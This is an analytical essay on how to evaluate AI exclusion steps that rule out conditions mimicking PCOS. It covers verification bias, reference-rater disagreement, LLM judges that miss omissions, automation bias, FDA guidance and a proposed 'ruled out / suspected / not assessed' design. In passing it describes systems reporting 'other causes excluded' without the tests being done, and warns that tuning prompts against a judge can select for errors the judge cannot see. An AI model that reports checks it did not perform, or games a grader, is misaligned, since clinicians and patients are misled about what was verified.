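A reference test, such as a blood test or a stimulation test, can settle a disagreement between the clinician and the system, but evaluators often give it only to some patients. This causes verification bias when the result under study influences who gets the reference test.

Suppose an exclusion step flags 80 of 1,000 women, and stimulation tests confirm NCCAH in 30 of the 80. Another 10 women with NCCAH are among the 920 who passed, so the step's true sensitivity is 30 of 40, or 75%. If nobody tests the women who passed, the evaluator knows of only the 30 cases the step flagged, so its sensitivity looks like 100%.

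Suppose the evaluator also tests a random tenth of the women who passed. On average, those 92 tests reveal one of the ten missed cases. The raw figure is then 30 of 31, or 97%. This is still far too high because the evaluator tested every flagged woman but only a tenth of the rest.

The correction is to weight each woman by the inverse of her chance of being tested. Every flagged woman counts once, and every tested woman who passed counts ten times:

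corrected sensitivity = 30 ÷ (30 + 1 × 10) = 75%

The same weighting corrects specificity. Among the tested women without NCCAH, 50 had a false alarm and 91 had passed, so the raw specificity is 65%. Counting each of those 91 ten times gives 910 of 960, or 95%.

This works on average, but a single study can be far off. The sample of 92 may contain no missed case, or several:

| Missed cases in the sample | Chance of this result | Raw sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity |
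|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 97% | 75% |
| 2 | 19% | 94% | 60% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 91% or less | 50% or less |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in published research. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of its 435 participants had the reference examination, which found no missed cases. One missed case would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%. In a much larger study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, a few more or fewer made little difference to the estimate.

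In the NCCAH example, testing half of the women who passed (460 instead of 92) would put the corrected sensitivity between 68% and 83% about nine times in ten.

The passed patients who get tested also have to be chosen at random. If doctors test the 10% of passed patients who worry them most, they might find four of the ten missed cases. Weighting each of those four by ten would give an estimate of 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of 43%, well below the true 75%.

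The FDA suggests a study design that can also detect mistakes the two methods share. Everyone on whom the methods disagree gets the reference test, along with a random sample of those on whom they agree. Testing only the disagreements is cheaper, but it misses every shared mistake. It can also raise the system's apparent accuracy but never lower it, because some apparent errors turn out to be correct and the apparent successes are never checked.

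Some studies use a weaker reference for patients who pass. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers checked whether signs of a clot appeared later. The equivalent for NCCAH would be to count a pass as correct if no doctor later diagnosed the disease. Since doctors often miss NCCAH for years, that standard would count most missed cases as correct.

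Verification bias is an old problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### When experts disagree

Using clinicians as the reference also raises the question of which clinicians.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose a course of action for the same 50 cases. Pairs of physicians made the same choice in 38–82% of cases, depending on the pair. Pairs of language models agreed more often, in 60–92% of cases. The study measured values, so some of the physicians' disagreement was probably reasonable.

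Doctors also disagree when they apply the same rules to the same material. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The AI's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement was the reference.

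Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish disagreements that reveal a mistake from those between defensible views. Both kinds occur in an exclusion step. If two doctors disagree about whether a record contains a 17-hydroxyprogesterone result, one of them has misread it, and a third person can settle it. If they disagree about whether a slightly high TSH explains a woman's irregular periods, both may be reasonable. Forcing a single answer would then penalise a system for agreeing with a reasonable minority.

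Sometimes a rater is unreliable. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians labelled 87.8% of the AI responses in one set unsafe, but only 5.8% in another. That physician also gave nearly identical written reasons for 79 of 90 items. The study excluded those ratings, which seems justified, but the problem might have gone unnoticed with only one rater and no written reasons.

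### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

Clinicians' verdicts are a less useful reference if the clinicians have already seen the system's. Suppose the clinician in the 1,000-woman example sees each of the system's passes first and drops half of the 20 flags that the system did not share. Agreement rises to 98%, and the system appears to catch 10 of 20 mimics instead of 10 of 30, although the system has not changed.

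In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists diagnosed 100 written cases, with three doctors per case, and could revise their answers after reading those of an AI, AMIE. Consensus on the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%.

Much of this may be real improvement, because the doctors' accuracy also rose, from about 84% to 87%. If their errors were independent, that gain alone would raise the share of cases that all three got right from 59% to 67%. The doctors were also more accurate than AMIE, which scored 83% on its own, so they did more than copy it. But a study without known answers could not have distinguished better judgement from imitation.

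*iSight* (2026) used two collections of stained tissue images, one of which had no established correct labels. On that collection, AI suggestions modestly raised agreement between pathologists, to an average kappa of 0.76, but without correct labels the researchers could not report accuracy.

Seeing a model's draft does not always have a large effect on agreement. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists labelled 893 cancer reports starting from a language model's draft, and also labelled 196 of them without it. Kappa, a measure of agreement, differed by an average of only 0.015 between the two conditions. But the pathologists were extracting facts already stated in the reports, which leaves less room for a draft to influence them than deciding whether a patient has a mimic condition.

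The safest approach is to collect the clinicians' verdicts before they see the AI's output. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* originally compared an AI's outlines of air spaces in the skull with versions that experts had corrected. Because the AI's outlines could have influenced those corrections, two experts later outlined 18 scans from scratch, without seeing the AI's work or each other's.

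### Language models as judges

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to review everything AI systems write, so developers increasingly use another language model to grade it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 134 healthcare studies that did this, 54 of them on clinical decision support. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 such studies, 13 of which had no validation by human experts.

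*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested judges on recognising when important information is absent, a skill that an exclusion step needs. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and collected responses from four models. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. The same four models then judged all the responses, and three physicians rated a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written each response or how the judges had scored it.

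| Rater | Responses rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Independent clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Independent clinician O | 52% |

All four judges were more lenient than clinician O. Compared with clinician G, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of the items, with a kappa of 0.47, so the evidence that the judges are lenient depends heavily on which clinician had the better standard.

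All four judges approved 31 of the responses, but clinician O rejected about a quarter of those. The choice of judge affected how the models ranked. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own responses to be overconfident, the second-best result. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which moved it to third.

The study is small, and Afrasyab, one of its three raters, founded the company that paid for it. Cutting messages in half also left 24 of the 33 distinct prompts behind the sample broken off in the middle of a word. Fourteen of the 33 were still answerable, so a confident answer to one of them was not necessarily unsafe.

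Judges can also be too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, also by Afrasyab, the main judge labeled 46 responses unsafe that a second judge considered safe, and both remaining clinicians agreed with the second judge every time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that a jury of language models tended to score more strictly than clinicians. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's bias on the specific task.

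Overall agreement is especially uninformative when a mimic is rare. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) compared a panel of three judges with two physicians on 95 simulated emergency conversations. Kappa was about 0.94–0.96 on whether the AI doctor had given in to the patient's demands. But the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the physicians applied to 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations. One judge used it at a similar rate, but the other two outvoted it. A majority vote could erase a correct warning about a mimic in the same way.

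LLM judges are also poor at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79–0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 0.50.

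Neither rewording the prompt nor taking a vote detected omissions well enough to be useful. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the conversation and checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A PCOS report that never mentions that the 17-hydroxyprogesterone test is missing has the same kind of flaw, and a judge looking for errors may approve it because everything it does mention is correct.

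The risk grows when developers use a judge to improve the system it grades. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that developers who keep whichever prompt scores highest may select for errors the judge doesn't detect. A judge that gives higher scores to definite answers could favour a prompt that produces "other causes excluded" over one that leads the system to report a missing test.

### What STARD-AI asks authors to report

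STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy that involve AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, developed it with more than 240 people from the field, and it adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version of the STARD checklist. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* bear directly on exclusion steps:

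| What authors should report | Why it matters for an exclusion step |
|---|---|
| The reference standard and the reason for choosing it | Shows whether a test or only a clinician's opinion ruled out the mimic |
| Whether its assessors had access to the AI's results | Shows whether the AI could have influenced the reference |
| How the study handled missing and indeterminate results | Shows whether an absent test counted as a pass |
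| The other diagnoses among patients without the target condition | Shows how many patients had each mimic |
| A table of the AI's results against the reference standard | Lets readers count the missed cases |

He and colleagues' evaluation of Mapis falls short on the last two.

A study can follow the checklist and still have an unsound design. Authors could meet the reporting requirement by stating that they gave the reference test only to patients the AI had flagged. But readers could then see that the study's sensitivity of 100% came from a design that could not detect missed cases.

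## Do clinicians catch what the exclusion step missed?

A missed mimic does little harm if the doctor reading the report catches it. Suppose the 27-year-old's report reads "PCOS confirmed. Other causes have been excluded." Her symptoms fit PCOS, which is the most common explanation for them, and nothing on the page looks abnormal. Her doctor would have to doubt a check marked as done to catch the mistake.

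A false alarm is easier to catch. If the report names hyperprolactinaemia, the doctor will usually repeat the prolactin test before treating it, and a normal second result will reveal the error. In the first example of 1,000 women, a doctor who rechecks the 17-hydroxyprogesterone results will find errors in about three in four of the raised results and one in 217 of the normal ones.

A doctor would therefore learn to trust the system by using it. If she saw two new candidates a week, she would encounter a missed case about once every two and a half years, and she probably wouldn't know it had been missed, because NCCAH can go undetected for years.

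### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. When the AI misses a mimic, a doctor can make both errors by accepting the PCOS diagnosis and not ordering the test that would have contradicted it.

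The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
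|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table compares good advice with bad, so some of the drop comes from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulation in which wrong advice pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals well below their accuracy without AI. According to the review, correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to the odds unless the participants were almost always wrong without AI.

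Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions contained no errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably understates the harm to those who read the bad advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the effect.

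One study found much more resistance to wrong AI answers among physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that wrong AI answers with explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the wrong answer came with a convincing rationale, and resistance increased with clinical experience.

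These results may differ because some wrong advice is easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. An experienced doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis if the case contradicts it. An endocrinologist who reads "17-OHP 1.9 ng/mL, afternoon sample, on prednisone" would probably want a repeat test. If she reads only "other causes have been excluded", she doesn't have the details she would need to question the result.

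None of these experiments tested whether participants would catch a false claim that other diseases had been ruled out. They all showed participants a wrong answer, which gave them something specific to disagree with, so doctors may be worse at noticing a missing test than these studies suggest. On the other hand, the suggestions in these experiments had high error rates. Thirty percent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and doctors might learn to distrust a real product that failed so often.

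Doctors may also use the software to save time. The ALLIANCE trial gave 82 physicians difficult rheumatology cases and either a certified AI diagnostic system or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. The AI group took 94 seconds per case, and the search group took 206. Reaching similar accuracy in about half the time is a benefit, but 94 seconds leaves little time to look for a test that isn't in the record. The researchers did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so the trial does not show how many the doctors would have caught.

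### How the format of an explanation matters

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's explanations help doctors spot its mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

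| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

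Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and override GPT-4's errors. This explanation fits the comparison with the list but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists shown only the diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those shown the reasoning.

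Part of the advantage of written reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed somewhat between formats. GPT-4 is now an old model, but even if a newer model makes fewer mistakes, those mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot.

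The result for the list is more worrying for an exclusion step. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, which makes doctors less likely to think of anything else. They cite older research in which people failed to notice missing branches in diagrams of possible faults. They didn't test this explanation directly, but a report that lists NCCAH, thyroid disease and high prolactin as excluded could likewise make a doctor less likely to think of Cushing's syndrome.

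### When the AI checks the doctor

Clinics can also reverse the roles, with the clinician making the diagnosis and the AI looking for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested this in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult.

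AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the record as the clinical officer filled it in. It showed a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer didn't have to prompt it and could ignore its suggestions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

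The trial therefore found no clear benefit for patients. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospitalisations and the other group had 17, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool.

The clinical records did improve. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the AI. The University of Birmingham reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in what they did for the patient.

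The clinical officers often failed to act fully on good advice, the opposite of automation bias. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians might therefore not order a 17-hydroxyprogesterone test even when correctly warned that the result is missing.

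AI Consult has one advantage over a system like Mapis because the clinician has to think about the patient first. Its weakness is the green signal, which may make a clinical officer who has forgotten a test less likely to reconsider. Agweyu and colleagues did not report how often the tool showed green when it should have warned. A 14-day trial also could not reveal the harm from a missed case of NCCAH, because that harm may appear only when the woman has children.

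### What US guidance expects

The FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the raw output of a laboratory instrument.
2. It works with medical information, which can include finished laboratory results and written scan reports.
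3. It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A PCOS system that reads laboratory values and written ultrasound reports could meet the first two criteria. The third is harder, because software that gives one specific diagnosis normally fails it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may offer a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", for a professional to review and finalise.

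That condition depends on the exclusion step. In the earlier example, the risk of NCCAH was about 0.5% after a normal result and 4% without a test. The guidance gives no numerical threshold, but whatever the threshold is, software that treats both women the same way cannot determine whether each woman's risk is above it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software needs and describe how they built and tested the software. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one example, acceptable software for treating kidney failure shows whether the record lacked any expected information. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion, partly because the doctor cannot see which information it used or which variables influenced the result.

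By the same reasoning, a report containing only the statement "other causes have been excluded" would probably fail. It omits the 17-hydroxyprogesterone value and the threshold, and doesn't show whether anyone did the test. Under the guidance, software should help the doctor review the basis for its conclusion. This statement gives her no reason to do so, although the developer could argue that she can look up the details in the patient's record.

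The guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach if it also makes independent review possible. Software that fails the criterion would come under FDA oversight as a device rather than being banned, and the developer might then have to show the agency that it works.

Even if the software meets the recommendation, a doctor could still miss a mimic. The software has to report missing information that it was built to look for, but a system that checks three mimics is not built to look for a cortisol result, so it would not report that one is missing. A value of 1.9 ng/mL also looks reassuring if the report leaves out the prednisone. And the criterion concerns whether the doctor can review the evidence, so meeting it does not ensure that she does.

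On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. The agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Their argument is strong for missed mimics, because a developer can measure the exclusion step's sensitivity on hundreds of confirmed cases, while a doctor may see only one missed case in years.

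### Doctors skip tests too

One defence of the exclusion step is that doctors also fail to rule out mimics, often because they never order the tests. This is probably true, but hard to quantify for PCOS. The completion rates of 82–88% in the review by Arshad and colleagues may not be percentages of individual women. The centres were also interested enough in PCOS to take part in a study, so ordinary clinics may test less.

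In the Nairobi trial, having an AI check the record did not increase testing for type 2 diabetes. Clinical officers classed about half of the adults as at risk, but tested only 5.8% of those patients without the AI and 5.1% with it. Many of the at-risk patients had come about an infection, so a diabetes test may not have been urgent.

Doctors sometimes skip tests, which is a good reason to help them but does little to justify an exclusion step that passes patients without results. The software reads records that the same doctors created, so the tests they skipped are missing from its data too. In the earlier example, 30% of the women had no test, and about 15 of the 40 cases of NCCAH went undetected. Software that reads every result perfectly but passes the untested women misses the same 15 cases as the doctors who skipped the tests.

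The software could also make things worse. If doctors see "other causes have been excluded" and order fewer tests, leaving 40% of the women untested, the number of missed cases rises to about 18.

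## What would make an exclusion step safer?

An exclusion step that can only pass a patient or name another cause cannot report a missing test. A safer version would label each mimic separately as "ruled out", "suspected" or "not assessed". The design below illustrates this for the three routine mimics of PCOS. Nobody has tried it on patients.

### Three outputs for each mimic

"Ruled out" should be the hardest output to get, requiring a named test with a value, a unit, a date and valid sampling conditions. For 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the sample should be taken early in the morning, in the first days of the menstrual cycle, from a woman who isn't taking steroids such as prednisone. If any of these details is missing, a normal value cannot rule out the mimic.

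```
def assess(mimic, result):
    if result is absent or pending:
        return "not assessed", "get a result for " + mimic.test

    if result has no value, unit or date:
        return "not assessed", "get the full report for " + mimic.test

    value = convert(result.value, result.unit, mimic.unit)

    if value is outside mimic.limits:
        return "suspected", mimic.next_step

    if sampling conditions are unknown or invalid:
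        return "not assessed", "repeat " + mimic.test

    return "ruled out", result

findings = [assess(m, record[m.test]) for m in routine_mimics]

if any finding is "suspected":
    diagnosis = "Meets PCOS criteria; investigate before confirming"
elif any finding is "not assessed":
    diagnosis = "Meets PCOS criteria; not confirmed"
else:
    diagnosis = "PCOS confirmed"

report = diagnosis + every finding with its evidence or next step
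```

The function checks the value before the sampling conditions because an abnormal result needs follow-up however the sample was taken. A 17-hydroxyprogesterone level of 5 ng/mL is a reason to investigate even if nobody recorded when the sample was taken. A level of 1.9 ng/mL with no recorded time cannot rule out NCCAH, because it might have been higher at 8 a.m.

Marking another condition as "suspected" leaves PCOS in place, because a woman can have both. The Mapis logic instead replaces PCOS with the other diagnosis. The next step can depend on the test result. A 17-hydroxyprogesterone level between 2 and 10 ng/mL leads to a stimulation test, but *Nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia due to 21-hydroxylase deficiency in women* treats a level above 10 ng/mL as establishing NCCAH.

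Here are three women with irregular periods and coarse facial hair. All their results have dates and valid sampling conditions.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSH | 1.8 mIU/L | 1.8 mIU/L | 1.8 mIU/L |
| Prolactin | 12 ng/mL | No result | 12 ng/mL |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 1.1 ng/mL | 1.1 ng/mL | "5", no unit |
| Thyroid disease | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
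| Hyperprolactinaemia | Ruled out | Not assessed | Ruled out |
| NCCAH | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not assessed |
| Diagnosis | PCOS confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Next step | None | Measure prolactin | Get the full 17-hydroxyprogesterone report |

Patient 3 may need only a phone call to the laboratory to check the unit of her result. If the result is 5 nmol/L, the step can rule out NCCAH, but if it is 5 ng/mL, she needs a stimulation test.

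### What belongs in code

Code should convert units, compare values with thresholds and check for missing data, because these tasks have exact answers. Clinicians should maintain a table of thresholds for each laboratory method, since Nakhleh and colleagues found that the best cut-off rose when the laboratory changed its test. Code should also block the diagnosis when a check fails, because an "if" statement does this every time, whereas the safety prompts that Handler and colleagues tried only made models hold back more often.

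Code should also name the missing test. In an experiment in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), diagnostic agents chose which piece of evidence to look at next. In only 7.2% of choices did they pick the piece that the researchers later determined would have helped most. That is a harsh standard, because the agents couldn't know what a result would show before they requested it. But an exclusion step for PCOS doesn't involve that choice, because its list of required tests is short and fixed.

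Drug effects and conflicting results need judgement. A rule can prompt a repeat 17-hydroxyprogesterone test for a patient taking prednisone tablets, but its author may not have thought of a steroid injection into a knee. A threshold cannot show whether a slightly high TSH explains a woman's irregular periods. A language model can search the notes for relevant facts for a doctor to interpret.

The model should be able to change "ruled out" to "not assessed", but never the reverse. If it flags a problem that isn't there, the patient has an unnecessary repeat test. If it misses the prednisone, the patient can still be harmed, so the doctor should also answer a direct question about steroids when ordering the test.

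*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which a language model translates the problem, code judges it, and a person sets the rules and audits the results. In Yin's own experiments, however, a model working alone solved all 20 maths problems in each of three runs, while a system that added code checks solved 16, 15 and 13. The code was reliable, but the outcome depended mostly on how the model had split up each problem. A threshold check likewise doesn't help if the model has copied the wrong number, so the exclusion step should read results directly from the laboratory's data wherever possible.

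### Scores with missing inputs

A missing value does not always prevent a conclusion. In work from August 2026, Yin used the Alvarado score, which estimates the likelihood of appendicitis from eight items, including symptoms, temperature and blood counts. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning appendicitis is more likely. When some items were missing, Yin's program calculated the lowest and highest scores the patient could have.

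In one case the possible scores ranged from 3 to 8, which meant appendicitis could be either unlikely or likely. The program therefore returned "indeterminate", although the language model had given a definite diagnosis. In another case the neutrophil count was missing and the possible scores ranged from 7 to 9. Even a score of 7 was high enough for the program to report high risk.

The study used one language model and only about 20 cases, all fictional. A simpler rule that checked for missing information, once Yin had adjusted it, had already flagged all three of the model's overconfident diagnoses without a false alarm. The score flagged the same three. The method is sensible, but very little evidence supports it, because catching three out of three is compatible with missing as many as 63% of such cases.

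The same reasoning applies to the PCOS criteria. The 27-year-old has two of the three features and has not had an ovarian scan, so her total is 2 or 3 and she meets the criteria either way. A woman with irregular periods, normal androgens and no scan has a total of 1 or 2, so her result is indeterminate.

It can also help when a unit is missing. If a laboratory reports only in ng/mL or nmol/L, a 17-hydroxyprogesterone value of 12 is above the threshold in either unit, so the code could return "suspected" immediately. A value of 1 is below the threshold in either unit, but leaving NCCAH as "not assessed" would be safer, because a record that has lost its unit may have lost other details too.

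### Tests before and after release

Developers can run five tests on the exclusion step:

| Test | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one value | Remove patient 1's prolactin | Hyperprolactinaemia becomes "not assessed" and PCOS "not confirmed"; nothing else changes |
| Change one unit | Convert 1.1 ng/mL to 3.3 nmol/L | No change |
| | Relabel 5 nmol/L as 5 ng/mL | NCCAH changes from "ruled out" to "suspected" |
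| Move one value across its threshold | Raise 17-hydroxyprogesterone from 1.9 to 2.1 ng/mL | NCCAH changes from "ruled out" to "suspected" |
| Insert known mimics | Add first test results from 100 women with confirmed NCCAH | "Suspected" for about 93, given the sensitivity in the Israeli study |
| Retest a random sample of passed patients | Give 300 of them a stimulation test | One or two cases of NCCAH |

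The first three tests need no confirmed diagnoses, because the edit determines the correct response. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) tried it on three simple models that predict heart disease. The models ranked patients well, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers made a risk factor worse, the predicted risk often fell. On each of the five checks, each model gave the wrong response in 28–87% of cases, except that one model always passed one check.

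Some of these failures may come from reversed labels in the data. In the original dataset, 139 of the 303 patients (46%) had heart disease, but the pilot reports 54.5%, so the models may have been predicting the absence of disease. If so, the tests exposed a serious mistake that the models' good scores had hidden.

In a separate experiment, the researchers made every blood pressure value negative and retrained the models, and the models' scores barely changed. A filter for impossible values then rejected every record. A similar filter would catch a value in ng/dL read as nmol/L, but it would miss the smaller error of confusing ng/mL with nmol/L.

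Tests that edit free text need more care. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) manually checked 967 apparent failures and found that 62% were real faults. An edit can also accidentally change the correct answer, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) kept only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. The models were still less accurate on the rewritten cases, so the wording itself was affecting them.

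Repeating or rewording information already in a case can change an AI's diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* reports that this changed the outcome in 8.3–31.7% of cases when a model worked alone, but in only 1.1–3.8% when it worked inside a structured system. A useful extra test is to repeat a sentence in the patient's notes and check that all three outputs stay the same.

Deletion tests can also reveal the diagnosis. *ClinVerse* (2026) suggests that explicitly marking an examination as unavailable may give agents a clue. If an evaluator deletes the 17-hydroxyprogesterone result only from the records of women with NCCAH, a model could learn to associate the missing result with the disease. The evaluator should also delete it from the records of women without NCCAH.

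Deleting one item at a time may miss some errors. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid different combinations of findings from five small models. Medical reviewers judged 11 of 130 selected patterns to be invalid, and all 11 involved absent findings. For example, "no recent travel" made one model favour an asthma flare. Hiding single findings revealed none of the 11, and hiding pairs revealed four. Developers of an exclusion step should therefore also test combinations, such as an afternoon sample from a woman on prednisone.

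The insertion test is worth repeating after every software update, because a check can stop running without anyone noticing. Yin found an example in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source tool for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. Turning on its fact-checking setting without enabling the component that does the checking had no effect and produced no warning, and contradictory facts got through all 30 times.

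Retesting patients the step has passed is the only one of the five tests that measures what the step misses in the clinic. If the remaining risk is 0.44%, stimulation tests on 300 of these women should find one or two cases of NCCAH. If 30% of candidates have no 17-hydroxyprogesterone result and the step passes them anyway, the expected number is about five. If no results reach the step, it is 12. A sample of 300 would reveal a complete loss of results, but chance could make it hard to tell a 30% loss from none.

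### Second readers and challenging agents

Another way to catch mistakes is to have a second model challenge the first. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent lists the three most likely diagnoses. Specialist agents then edit the case, for example by removing a symptom or replacing a test result, and measure how much the model's confidence changes. They discuss the results for several rounds, and if fewer than 75% of them agree, a judge chooses the diagnosis.

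The method had the highest average accuracy with each of the seven language models in the study. With GPT-5 mini, it averaged 62.1% across three sets of cases. Removing the edited cases lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model from 43.3% to 23.3%, but that was a difference of only six cases out of 30. Physicians found fewer factual errors in the system's explanations than in those of a model used alone, but still marked errors in 37.5% of their ratings.

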